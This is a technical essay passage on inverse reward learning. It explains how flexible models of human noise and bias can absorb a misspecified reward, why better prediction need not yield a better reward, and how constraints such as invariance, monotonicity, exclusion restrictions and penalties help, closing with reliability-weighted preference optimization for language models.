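### What the learned planners learned

The networks seem to have learned more about noise than about bias. For the six demonstrators without noise, the network that imitates an optimal agent earned 87% on average, the same as joint training from the rational start and the method with known rewards. Biases made little difference because, as Shah explained to Filan, the score mostly depends on identifying the best square. An analyst can usually identify that square from where a biased walker ends up.

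For the six noisy demonstrators, the network that imitates an optimal agent earned only 47%, while the network that imitates a Boltzmann agent earned 85%. Joint training from the rational start earned 86%, and the method with known rewards earned 92%. Much of the benefit of learning therefore came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy.

The clearest evidence of learning a bias comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. For these agents, the method with known rewards earned almost 99%, while no other method earned more than 83%. Shah had expected known rewards to help this much in general and was surprised that the average difference between the two main methods was so small.

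With the optimal demonstrator, replacing the neural network planner with the exact planner raised the reward earned from under 90% to 98.1%. The network, which dates from 2016, ran for only ten iterations, and Shah thought this was too few for it to represent optimal planning exactly. Each iteration passes information about value between neighbouring squares, but opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart. The exact planner can't adapt, however, and it earned only 8.7% with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator.

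A modern network would probably plan better and so lose less reward to approximation. That alone wouldn't solve the problem of training without a rational start, because a more capable planner can reproduce the same behaviour from an even wider range of rewards.

It is also unclear how well the rational start would work with real people. All the demonstrators were simulated, and most were close enough to optimal for the assumption behind the rational start to help. Real people may be furthest from optimal at the tasks where they most need an assistant.

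### Biases with names

An analyst can specify a few biases and estimate only their strength, instead of learning the whole planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do this for people walking to lunch, who can choose a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut shop. A delay of d steps divides the value of a meal by 1 + kd, which makes nearby donuts tempting. The analyst infers the value of each meal, the discount rate k, the parameter β, the person's beliefs about which places are open, and whether she foresees her own temptation.

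Even these few parameters can substitute for one another. Suppose a walker heads for the cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Either her β is low or she failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

Another walker takes a longer route to the cafe, avoiding the donut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, her β may be low, or she may have been heading to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The last explanation works only if she values noodles highly, so inferring a false belief also changes the inferred reward.

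Evans and colleagues then consider someone who eats donuts on two days and takes the long route to the cafe on a third. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and treats the third day as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and this rises if the prior makes high noise less likely. The inferred preference therefore depends partly on the prior over β.

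When the researchers showed the same three days to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points. The model's estimate is reasonably close to this, but both figures are close to 50%. The agreement also shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's, since her actual preference was not independently known.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) estimates a single limitation, forgetting. A simulated user looks at an object in one room of a T-shaped maze, then has to walk to the end of the maze with the matching object. At each step, she loses each memory of the object with probability θ, but she plans as well as her memory allows. With a perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the correct end. At θ = 0.7 she sometimes goes back to check, and at θ = 1 she guesses without looking.

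From 100 observed steps, the method estimates θ with an average error below 0.01. With less data, it can fail to distinguish between values such as 0.4 and 0.6, because different degrees of forgetfulness can lead to similar actions.

The method's success depends on knowing the user's reward, the maze and how memories fade. It has to attribute anything unexpected in her behaviour to θ or random noise. If a user with a perfect memory goes back to the room because she likes looking at the object, the method would probably infer that she is forgetful.

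Zhu, Katt and Kaski also trained an assistant that acts on these estimates. It mostly reminds moderately forgetful users of what they saw and tells severely forgetful users which way to go. It would keep reminding this user of something she already remembers.

A model with a fixed bias can also misinterpret the behavior of someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality assumes a fixed policy. A newcomer to a city may take many wrong turns in her first month and few in her second. A model that can't represent learning has to attribute the early wrong turns to noise, a lasting bias or a fondness for long routes.

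### What a named bias can still absorb

Economists have worked out how much freedom remains after the analyst has named the bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who give too little weight to everything after the present moment, and know that they will do so again. Such a person values an action at

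immediate reward + b·γ·(expected later value)

The present-bias factor b equals 1 for someone without the bias and is lower for someone more impatient. Abbring and colleagues prove that, whatever b and γ the analyst assumes, some set of immediate rewards reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. The set is unique once the analyst sets the reward of one reference action to zero. Choices alone therefore can't reveal whether people are present-biased if the reward can be any function of the situation, the action and the period.

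Estimating the bias requires restrictions on the reward. For example, the analyst might assume that two situations differ in their later consequences but not in their immediate rewards. For the discount factor alone, Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that one such restriction leaves a finite number of possible values, though sometimes more than one. The restriction also rules out some patterns of choice, so data can contradict it.

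When the model also includes present bias, Abbring and colleagues find that two restrictions leave finitely many combinations of b and γ. In finite samples, however, an analyst can estimate the product b·γ far more precisely than either factor, because b and γ have nearly the same effect on choices.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) reaches a more positive result for problems that end on a known date, showing that changes in choice probabilities over time can determine the rewards and both discount factors. This result can't hold if the rewards can change freely in every period, since the theorem of Abbring and colleagues would then apply.

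The same confusion can arise when the reward is fixed but lacks a feature. Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to go for a run and whether to cook a healthy dinner. Each takes 2 points of effort now and brings 4 points of health later. She also dislikes running in the dark, which subtracts another 2 points from the run. She has no present bias, and β and γ are both 1. The run is therefore worth 0 points overall and the dinner 2.

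| | Evening run | Healthy dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | 50% | 88% |
| Prediction without the dark, b = 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Prediction without the dark, b = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction without the dark, best shared b (0.70) | 69% | 69% |

An analyst who records her runs but not whether it was dark will estimate b = 0.5, since −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0. The model then predicts her runs perfectly and implies that she neglects her future health. An assistant that corrects for this supposed bias would urge her to run every evening.

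The dinners make the error easier to notice, because the same b has to fit both decisions. The model predicts the same rate for running and cooking, but she cooks much more often than she runs. The best shared value of b is 0.70, which lowers the average loss from 0.746 to 0.619, while the true reward would lower it to 0.529. A single named bias closes nearly 60% of the gap, even though she doesn't have that bias.

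Giving each decision its own b would remove this misfit. With b = 0.5 for running and b = 1 for cooking, the model would match both rates exactly and treat her dislike of the dark as impatience that affects only her running.

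## Why better prediction need not mean a better reward

Analysts usually choose between rationality models by comparing how well they predict held-out choices. The model with a separate b for running and cooking would do perfectly in this comparison, despite its wrong reward. The reason is an argument with three premises:

1. The likelihood of a set of choices depends on the reward and the rationality model only through the choice probabilities that they jointly predict.
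2. Some pairs with a wrong reward predict the same probabilities as the right pair, or nearly the same.
3. The held-out choices come from the same kinds of situation as the choices used for fitting.

If all three are true, held-out likelihood can't rank the right pair above the wrong ones. The first is true by definition, but the other two hold only in some datasets.

### Prediction without a reward

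*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no method that uses only those data can tell the rewards apart. A prior may favour one of them, but that preference doesn't come from the data.

A model can even predict as well as the true reward without containing a reward. Rawat and Rust contrast methods that infer preferences with "reduced-form" models, which only summarize behaviour. The machine learning equivalent is imitation learning, which trains a model to map situations to actions. For the traveller who dislikes the dark park, a two-entry table (park on 88% of mornings and 62% of evenings) has a held-out loss of 0.514, the same as her true reward. If a reward combined with a flexible rationality model also scores 0.514, the score alone doesn't show that the reward contributed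 anything.

### Ties and near-ties

The second premise is exactly true when people choose between two options and β is free in each situation. With more options, or a shared β, a wrong reward has to satisfy more equalities, so exact ties are rarer. A wrong pair can also predict better than pairs with much more accurate rewards. Joint training without a rational start produced such a pair in the grid experiments of Shah and colleagues.

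Different rewards can fit behaviour almost equally well even when the rationality model is fixed. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a distance between rewards that ignores harmless differences such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that for any rationality model whose choice probabilities change continuously with the reward, some pairs of rewards have a distance close to 1 but produce almost identical behaviour.

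For example, with β = 1, an option is chosen 50.25% of the time if it is 0.01 points better than its alternative and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 points worse. An analyst would need nearly 80,000 choices to have an 80% chance of telling these opposite rewards apart.

When β is known, a person who chooses almost at random must be almost indifferent, so acting on the wrong reward does her very little harm. But if β is free, the same 50.25% could come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, in which case acting on the wrong reward could do her serious harm.

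### When a new environment breaks the tie

The third premise holds if an analyst splits her data at random. She could instead hold out a whole environment, such as evenings when roadworks change how many minutes the traveller saves by walking through the park. The dark still lowers the park's value by 1.5 points on those evenings.

| Minutes saved by the park | True difference | Takes the park | Time-only prediction, β = 0.25 | β that would match her choices |
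|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 92% | 73% | 0.63 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 82% | 68% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% | 56% | −0.50 |

The time-only reward predicts as well as the true reward only at eight minutes, where the analyst fitted β. If she keeps β at 0.25, its loss on the four-minute evenings is 0.069 nats per trip higher than the true reward's. She would then need fewer than 60 of those evenings for an 80% chance of detecting the error.

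If the analyst refits β for each level of traffic, the time-only reward matches the 12- and 16-minute evenings exactly. The fitted β rises with the minutes saved, which seems reasonable, since people plausibly pay more attention when more is at stake. She may therefore believe she has discovered something about attention, when the learned rationality model has carried the reward's error into the new environments. Only the four-minute evenings would still reveal the error, provided β can't be negative.

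A new environment tests the reward only if the rationality model cannot adjust to that environment. A network that calculates β from features of the situation is an intermediate case. Its predictions are fixed before the new data arrive, so they can fail. But if parks in the next city are also dark in the evening and cutting through them also saves about eight minutes, a β of 0.25 for evenings will predict well there too, even if the reward is wrong.

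If two pairs of reward and rationality model predict the same choices in every state, changing only where people start won't distinguish them, because it just changes how often each state comes up. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) makes the related point that two rewards that rank policies in the same order still do so from any mix of starting points.

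Another option is to change how carefully people choose. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot asks a person for new demonstrations that focus on features they seem to have neglected. The method gives those features a higher β in the new demonstrations but assumes the same reward throughout. If the traveller and her careless brother both agreed to choose their evening routes carefully, his β might rise to 1 and he would take the park on 88% of evenings, while she would stay at 62%.

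This works only if the analyst is right about how attention changed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* sets its high and low βs by tuning on simulated feedback. An analyst who refit β in the time-only model to the new trips would get 0.25 for the sister again, and might conclude that she hadn't tried.

### A predictive check that can't fail

A posterior predictive check on choice rates doesn't compare models with each other, but whether it can find the error still depends on β. Suppose the analyst has 100 morning trips and 100 evening trips for the traveller. With the time-only reward and a single β, the simulated datasets have her in the park on 75 of each 100 trips, give or take five. The real counts are 88 and 62, so the model fails the check, as it should.

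With a separate β for each time of day and a weak prior, the simulated evening counts centre on about 62, give or take seven. The real count falls in the middle of that range because the analyst fitted β to match it. In a two-option situation, β(s) is fitted by matching the predicted rate to the observed one, so checking those rates only confirms that the fitting procedure worked. The brother's data would pass this check for the same reason.

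The check can still fail when the reward ranks the option chosen less often first and β can't be negative, as on the traveller's late-night trips.

A summary is more useful if the fitting procedure doesn't match it automatically. Suppose the park saves 4 minutes on half of the evenings and 12 on the rest, and β must be the same on all of them. The best β is 0.36, which predicts rates of 59% on the 4-minute evenings and 75% on the 12-minute evenings. Her actual rates are 38% and 82%, so 100 evenings of each kind would easily reveal the problem. If β could differ between the two kinds of evening, the check would again miss the error on the 12-minute evenings.

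### Evidence that better human models give better rewards

None of this shows that better prediction usually leads to worse rewards. One might reply that the examples are contrived and that, in practice, a more accurate model of people gives more accurate rewards. Hong and colleagues provide the best support for this reply. Their worst case is contrived, and their bound on the reward error rests on two main assumptions:

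- Exactly one set of reward weights θ* fits the data best under the correct model of the person.
- The log-probability of each action, as a function of the weights, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again.

The second assumption can fail in simple cases. In one of their examples, on a three-by-three grid, moving up is the best action when a weight is low or high but not when it is in between. When both assumptions hold, their theorem states that

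E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·E_s[KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̂(· | s; θ*))]

Here θ̂ is the inferred set of weights, π* is how the person really chooses, and π̂ is the assumed model. The average is over the states the person visits.

Hong and colleagues first tested the relationship in simulation. In three small grids, a walker could head past lava to a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer one worth 1. They made the walker increasingly overconfident about not slipping, or increasingly short-sighted, and inferred the value of the goal with a model that had neither bias. Small errors in the model of the walker produced only small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, including when the simulated player was still learning the game.

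The human data came from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then built a series of human models that mixed the imitator with a near-optimal player in different proportions. As the imitator's share rose, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

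These results are encouraging, and they are more informative than the bounds Hong and colleagues derive for particular biases, because those bounds are loose. With their grid settings, an error of 0.01 in the walker's beliefs about slipping could allow a model error of up to 750 nats, while guessing at random among the five actions has a loss of only 1.6 nats.

But in the human experiment, the researchers built each model to be closer to real behaviour than the last, and they knew where the pad was. An analyst who fits the reward and the rationality model together has neither advantage. Her model can fit the data better while describing less accurately how the person responds to rewards.

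### The error that a joint fit hides

The theorem measures the human model's error at the true reward θ*, which an analyst can't calculate because she doesn't know θ*. Held-out loss only measures how well the model predicts at the reward she inferred.

The difference becomes clear from a short derivation. (The proof by Hong and colleagues contains a step that doesn't hold in general, because it treats choices made under the true reward as if they came from the inferred one. With unlimited data, this derivation gives the same bound.) If the loss curves upwards by at least c around its minimum θ̂, then

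‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·[loss at θ* − loss at θ̂]

Held-out data can be used to estimate the loss at θ̂ but not the loss at θ*. Lowering the loss at θ̂ tightens the bound only if the loss at θ* also falls.

Suppose the traveller's analyst now adds lighting to the reward, as an unknown penalty between 0 and 2 points. She keeps β at 0.25, the value she learned for evenings from the time-only fit. The best-fitting penalty is then 0, which gives perfect predictions. At the true penalty of 1.5, the same model predicts that the traveller takes the park on 53% of evenings instead of the actual 62%, an error of only 0.017 nats.

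Although this looks negligible, the inferred penalty is wrong by 1.5 points, a squared error of 2.25, where the theorem allows up to 2.31. The bound is loose because the loss curves much less when β is low, so 2/c is about 136 here, compared with 19 for β = 1. If the analyst fits β and the penalty together, lowering both can leave the predictions unchanged. The loss then has no curvature in that direction, so c is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

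Skalse and Abate also object to the theorem's assumptions because more than one reward usually fits best and it is unclear how often the curvature condition holds. They add that two sets of reward values can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. This last objection matters less when the reward is one meaningful number, such as the position of a landing pad.

If the reward can be any function, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor γ can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This result is much more pessimistic than the presumption in the same researchers' 2023 paper that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies.

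If the analyst assumes that the cyclist's γ is 0.99, adding 990 points for reaching the bridge and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later changes no predictions, because the later penalty is discounted to 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and cancels the bonus. If the cyclist's γ is really 0.98, the same change gives her a net 990 − 980 = 10 points for crossing the bridge, which could easily outweigh her real reasons for choosing a route.

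Hong and colleagues proved that reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in γ. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the reward. If the reward has only one unknown number, such as the value of a goal, the bridge trick is impossible. Their bound therefore depends on considering only a small set of possible rewards, which is also more likely to leave out something that matters.

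### Errors that do less harm

*Human irrationality* found that getting the kind of bias right often mattered more for inferring the reward than getting its strength right. The researchers ran exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate rewards, and scored each human model by the posterior probability of the true reward. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice could score worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better.

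Even assuming the wrong kind of bias could be tolerable if it was similar to the real one. One simulated person planned only a few steps ahead, and another discounted later rewards too heavily. Modeling either person with the other's bias still gave better inferences than assuming Boltzmann choice.

A bias can also make behaviour more informative if the analyst models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever speed they preferred. Their behaviour provided 0.004 of the 1.386 nats needed to identify the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead provided 0.696 nats, because they would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

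This is a good reason to model biases, but it doesn't show that choosing models by held-out likelihood will identify the right kind of bias. The researchers could score the inferred rewards only because they had chosen the true rewards themselves. As they explain, experimenters who tried to measure real people's rewards would need their own assumptions about how biases affect what people do and report.

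Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who assumes perfectly optimal choice has no protection against mistakes about how people choose. Assuming Boltzmann choice is much safer, because it tolerates some errors, such as a β that varies with the situation, as long as the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies.

This may be a reason to keep β fixed when the reward is very flexible. The traveller's brother doesn't mind the dark but is careless in the evening. Fitting a free reward to his choices with β fixed at 1 makes the park 0.5 points better in the evening, when it is really 2 points better. His best route still scores highest under the inferred reward on every trip. But after the gate closes and the detour takes a point off the park, the streets score higher under the inferred reward, even though the park is still a point better for him. The same reward still ranks the routes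 correctly for his sister.

These guarantees don't cover absorption, because they assume that the true reward is one of the candidates.

### Deleting a feature on purpose

An analyst can measure how much reward error her rationality model can absorb by introducing an error herself. She takes a feature she has good reason to think matters, removes it from the reward, and refits everything else. Then she compares the held-out loss, β and the remaining reward weights with their earlier values.

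In this version of the example, the tenant wants low rent and sunlight, and the analyst has recorded both features. Low rent is still worth 2 points.

| Reward | Rationality model | Loss | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and sunlight | One β | 0.392 | 1 |
| Rent only | β fixed at 1 | 0.645 | (fixed) |
| Rent only | One β | 0.572 | 0.53 |
| Rent only | β may depend on which flat is sunny | 0.392 | 2 and 0 |

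The results have different meanings depending on what changes:

- If the loss rises and β barely moves, the rationality model can't absorb this feature, so a similar omission would probably show up as a poor fit.
- If β changes and the loss barely rises, the rationality model absorbs the feature almost completely, as in the last row.
- If neither changes, the feature may not affect these choices, or another feature may have taken its place.

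The remaining weights help to interpret the third result. Suppose the cheaper flat were always the sunny one. If the analyst removed sunlight from the reward model and refitted the value of low rent with β kept at 1, that value would double from 2 points to 4 and the loss would stay at 0.090. The new reward would strongly favour a cheap, dark flat over an expensive, sunny one, although the tenant is indifferent between them.

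The last two rows of the table differ because β can depend on different inputs in each. In the last row, the analyst removed sunlight from the reward but not from the inputs to β. To imitate a feature that nobody recorded, she should remove it from both. But a network that calculates β from, say, photographs of the flats may detect sunlight even if nobody recorded it as a feature, so it makes sense to run the test both ways.

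The test only measures how well the rationality model absorbs a feature the analyst knows about, and an unknown feature may be easier or harder to absorb. Repeating the test with several features would give a better idea of the risk. A high rate of absorption shows that a good fit is weak evidence for the current reward, but it doesn't prove that the reward is wrong.

### Reporting a range of rewards

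When several rationality models fit about equally well, the analyst can report how the inferred reward differs between them. Suppose the analyst includes lighting in the traveller's reward but doesn't know the traveller's evening β. Any penalty for the dark fits perfectly if β × (2 − penalty) = 0.5.

| Evening β | Penalty for the dark | Value lost to mistakes per evening | Park's advantage with the gate closed |
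|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.19 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.09 | −0.75 |

All four rows have the same held-out loss, but they disagree about which route she should take when the gate is closed.

The third column uses an idea from *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), which grades a reward by how far a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under that reward. An analyst can set limits on this shortfall instead of assuming a particular β. For instance, someone who thinks the traveller loses at most 0.4 points an evening can exclude the first row. The analyst still has to assume something about the person's rationality, since the same limit would exclude the correct reward for the traveller's brother.

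In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error when several rewards remain possible. For estimating how much better one policy is than another, this answer is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values those rewards allow, and its worst-case error is half the distance between them.

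In one simulation, a driver called Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the method estimates how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the value could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The method therefore takes the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true value is 0.39. Choosing arbitrarily among the rewards still consistent with the data could have given an error of up to 1.64.

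The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those that remain. If the traveller's analyst had no record of lighting, the time-only reward would put the park 1 point ahead with the gate closed, whatever β she tried, so the range would be a single wrong number. A narrow range is therefore reassuring only if the analyst has varied the features in the reward as well as the rationality model.

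With lighting included and no upper limit on β, the park's advantage could be anywhere between −1 and 1. The midpoint estimate of 0 could be off by as much as 1, so the analyst has no basis for recommending either route. But if she has good reason to believe that the traveller's β in the evening is at least half its morning value of 1, the range shrinks to between −1 and 0. The streets are then at least as good as the park under every remaining reward, and the analyst can recommend them without knowing exactly how much the traveller dislikes the dark.

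## Constraints built into the rationality model

The assumption that the traveller's evening β is at least half its morning value was enough to decide which route to recommend when the gate is closed. Such an assumption rules out some explanations that attribute behaviour to noise, so a wrong reward that depends on them no longer fits. But if people behave in a way the assumption rules out, even the right reward will fit badly.

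### The same noise in related situations

Since unrestricted errors can fit any behaviour in a single game, Haile and colleagues propose tests that compare related games. Their main assumption, called Invariance, is that a player's errors have the same joint distribution whatever the payoffs. The errors don't have to be Boltzmann, and they may be larger for some actions than for others.

For two games that differ only in their payoffs, one test has three steps:

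1. Calculate the expected payoff of each action in both games, using the opponents' observed choices, and subtract the average over the player's actions.
2. Rank the actions by how much this figure rises from the first game to the second.
3. Add up the choice probabilities from the top of the ranking. For any number k, the player must choose one of the top k actions at least as often in the second game as in the first.

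The last step holds because, from the first game to the second, no top k action's payoff falls relative to that of any action outside the top k. Any set of errors that led the player to choose a top k action in the first game would therefore also lead to one in the second.

The test also works for one person choosing alone. On evenings when roadworks increase the park's advantage to 12 minutes, the time-only reward puts the park 3 points ahead, compared with 2 in the morning. Invariance then requires the traveller to take the park at least as often on those evenings as in the morning, but she takes it 82% of the time on those evenings and 88% in the morning. A separate β of 0.5 for those evenings would have fully absorbed this difference.

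Holding the noise fixed can also make a test much more sensitive. When the lit path saves one minute, the time-only reward with a separate β for evenings fits so well that an analyst would need nearly 1,400 evenings to notice the error. Each of the three routes takes the same time in the morning as in the evening, but the traveller chooses the park on 76% of morning trips and 42% of evening trips. Under Invariance, equal recorded values must lead to equal choice rates, so about 30 mornings and 30 evenings would be enough to detect the error.

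However, Invariance can't expose a missing feature that never varies. Suppose the analyst has data only from dark evenings. The traveller takes the park more often the more minutes it saves, as Invariance requires. The time-only reward can fit these choices with a single noise distribution that usually counts against the park but still averages zero. To detect the misspecification in these data, the analyst would also have to restrict the shape of the noise, for example by assuming Boltzmann choice with one β.

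If noise really does vary, imposing Invariance causes errors in the reward estimate instead. This happened when the analyst fixed β at 1 for the traveller's brother and so underestimated how much he valued the park in the evening.

Noise may also grow with the stakes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They describe a rule in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its payoff raised to a power that plays the role of β, so only payoff ratios matter. With β = 1, people would choose $2 over $1 two-thirds of the time, and $200 over $100 just as often. They cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which choices didn't become less variable as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

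An analyst who assumes Invariance can still fit such choices by changing the reward. Since x^β = exp(β·log x), the rule is identical to Boltzmann choice with a fixed β and the logarithm of the payoff as the reward. She would infer that the value of extra money falls quickly as the payoff grows, when people may just be judging large sums less precisely. The two explanations predict the same choices between sure payments but can predict different choices when gambles are involved. A sure $20 has a higher expected reward than an even chance of $1 or $100 if the reward is logarithmic, but a lower one if the reward equals the payoff.

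Haile and colleagues consider another approach particularly promising because it assumes less about the noise. The experimenter removes some of the options and assumes only that the errors and expected payoffs of the remaining options stay the same. Under this assumption, removing an option must never make a person less likely to choose any of the others. With three options, comparing the full set with all three pairs gives nine inequalities, some of which combine several sets of options.

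These inequalities contain only choice probabilities, not payoffs, so a model with the wrong reward can satisfy them as easily as one with the right reward. That makes them of little use for finding a missing feature. If they fail, people aren't behaving as if they add random errors to fixed values, and the rationality model needs to change.

### Choosing better options more often

Goeree and colleagues restrict how choices respond to values instead of describing the errors behind them. They call a response "regular" if it meets four conditions:

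- Every option has some chance of being chosen.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly with the values.
- Raising the value of one option, with the others fixed, makes people choose it more often (responsiveness).
- People choose an option with a higher value more often than one with a lower value (monotonicity).

These conditions can rule out a lot without a formula for the noise. In one example, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player gets 9 points for Up and Left, 1 point for Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. The column player gets 1 point when the row player gets −1, and −1 otherwise.

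Up has the higher expected payoff if the column player chooses Left more than a sixth of the time. Left has the higher expected payoff if the row player chooses Up less than half the time. Monotonicity therefore allows only outcomes in which the row player chooses Up at least half the time and the column player chooses Left between a sixth and half the time. These outcomes make up 16.7% of all possible combinations of the two probabilities.

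Goeree and colleagues also show that Boltzmann choice can produce any combination inside this region if each player has a separate β. In this game, monotonicity therefore rules out no more combinations than Boltzmann choice with a free positive β for each player.

Monotonicity can therefore expose a wrong reward only when the traveller's choices reverse the order that the reward predicts. This happens on the late-night trip, where she takes the park only 27% of the time, contrary to the time-only reward. On the evening trip, monotonicity requires only a rate above 50%, so her 62% is acceptable, as is any flatter or steeper response that keeps the order. Detecting the flattened response requires applying the same regular response function to both trips, because equal values must then lead to equal choices.

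An analyst could go further and require only that higher-valued options be chosen more often. Choices would not have to respond smoothly to value or in the same way across situations. For K options with different values, this ranking allows one in K! of all possible sets of choice probabilities, which is half for two options, a sixth for three and one in 24 for four. Larger sets of options make a test of this ranking much stronger, provided the wrong reward puts some of them in the wrong order.

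Monotonicity can fail when people judge some options less precisely than others. Goeree and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses among options worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The person's errors have a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The person sometimes overestimates the worst option enough to choose it, but almost never chooses the middle one, because the best option nearly always looks better. If the errors are normal, the person chooses the worst option about 26% of the time, not about half the time as Goeree and colleagues state. An analyst who assumed monotonicity would wrongly infer that the worst option was better than the middle one.

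Systematic biases have the same effect. If the woman who walks past the donut shop prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation on two days out of three, monotonicity implies that she prefers donuts. In 2005, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people choose worse options more often in this way. But an experimenter can observe such a reversal only if she knows what the options are worth to people, as when she pays them in money.

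### Features that may affect the reward but not the noise

An exclusion restriction lets β depend on some variables but not others. Suppose the analyst allows β to vary with the time of day, since people get tired, but assumes lighting affects only the reward, because it changes how safe the park feels. If she forgets to include lighting in the reward, β can't vary with lighting to make up for the omission.

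Preventing β from depending on lighting can expose a reward that wrongly omits it, if lighting varies separately from the time of day. Suppose half of the evening trips are in summer, when it is still light, and the traveller takes the park on 88% of light evenings and 62% of dark ones. A reward based only on time must predict the same rate for both, because β can't depend on lighting. Its best prediction is 75%, and the analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit with about 85 evenings.

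Her brother is tired in the evening whether or not it is dark, so he takes the park 62% of the time either way. The time-only reward with an evening β of 0.25 fits his choices perfectly. The exclusion restriction therefore separates the siblings, which held-out likelihood could not do when every evening was dark.

The restriction has little effect if the variables allowed to affect β also predict lighting. If every trip after six o'clock is in the dark and every earlier trip is in daylight, a β that depends on the hour can absorb the whole effect of darkness. A neural network that can predict lighting from its other inputs can do the same.

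The restriction may also be false. Suppose a friend doesn't mind the dark but can't read the signposts in it, so his β is 1 on light evenings and 0.25 on dark ones. His rates would be 88% and 62%, the same as the traveller's, and the analyst would infer a dislike of the dark that he doesn't have. She therefore needs a reason beyond the choices themselves to exclude a variable from the noise.

Haile and colleagues suggest a weaker alternative to Invariance for games, which works as an exclusion restriction. They assume that a player's errors don't change when only the opponent's payoffs do. The opponent may then play differently, which changes the player's expected payoffs but not her errors.

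Requiring that a player's noise not depend on her opponent's payoffs could help settle whether the noise that Zhu and colleagues learned from thousands of games hides a concern for the other player. In the earlier example, a player with such a concern took 10 extra points for herself 79% of the time when this helped her opponent and 67% of the time when it hurt the opponent. Her own payoffs are the same in both games, so under this constraint a reward based only on her own points must predict equal rates, and about 220 choices in each game would probably reveal the error. But if a conflict of interest makes people hesitate and choose less carefully, the test would misclassify that hesitation as concern for the opponent.

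### A price for departing from the default

An analyst can penalize unusual noise instead of ruling it out. The fit then departs from a default, such as one β for everyone, only if the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty. Starting a learned planner near optimal behaviour has a similar purpose but affects only where the search begins.

Whether a penalty prevents absorption depends on how it grows with the data. Suppose the penalty for a separate evening β is fixed at 10 nats. For the traveller, separate βs improve the fit by 0.046 nats per trip, so the improvement exceeds the penalty after about 220 trips. With more data, the penalty becomes negligible and the model absorbs the reward misspecification as before.

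A penalty on each choice doesn't fade in this way. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) use one to train language models in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant, as that response's reward.

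If p is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's reported preference, Luo and colleagues replace it with

w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

The reliability weight w is between 0 and 1, and each comparison has its own. At w = 1 the method trusts the label, at w = ½ it ignores it, and at w = 0 it reverses it. Without a penalty, these weights could explain away every label that contradicted the reward. The penalty depends on u = −log w:

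penalty = λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The constants λ and a control how quickly the penalty rises and where it levels off. A comparison that the model predicts correctly, or gets only slightly wrong, keeps a weight of exactly 1. Stronger contradictions lower the weight. Because the penalty levels off, the method can reverse a label completely for a finite penalty. Reversing a label instead of trusting it raises the log-likelihood by the reward gap between the two responses, so a reversal is worthwhile only if that gap exceeds the penalty.

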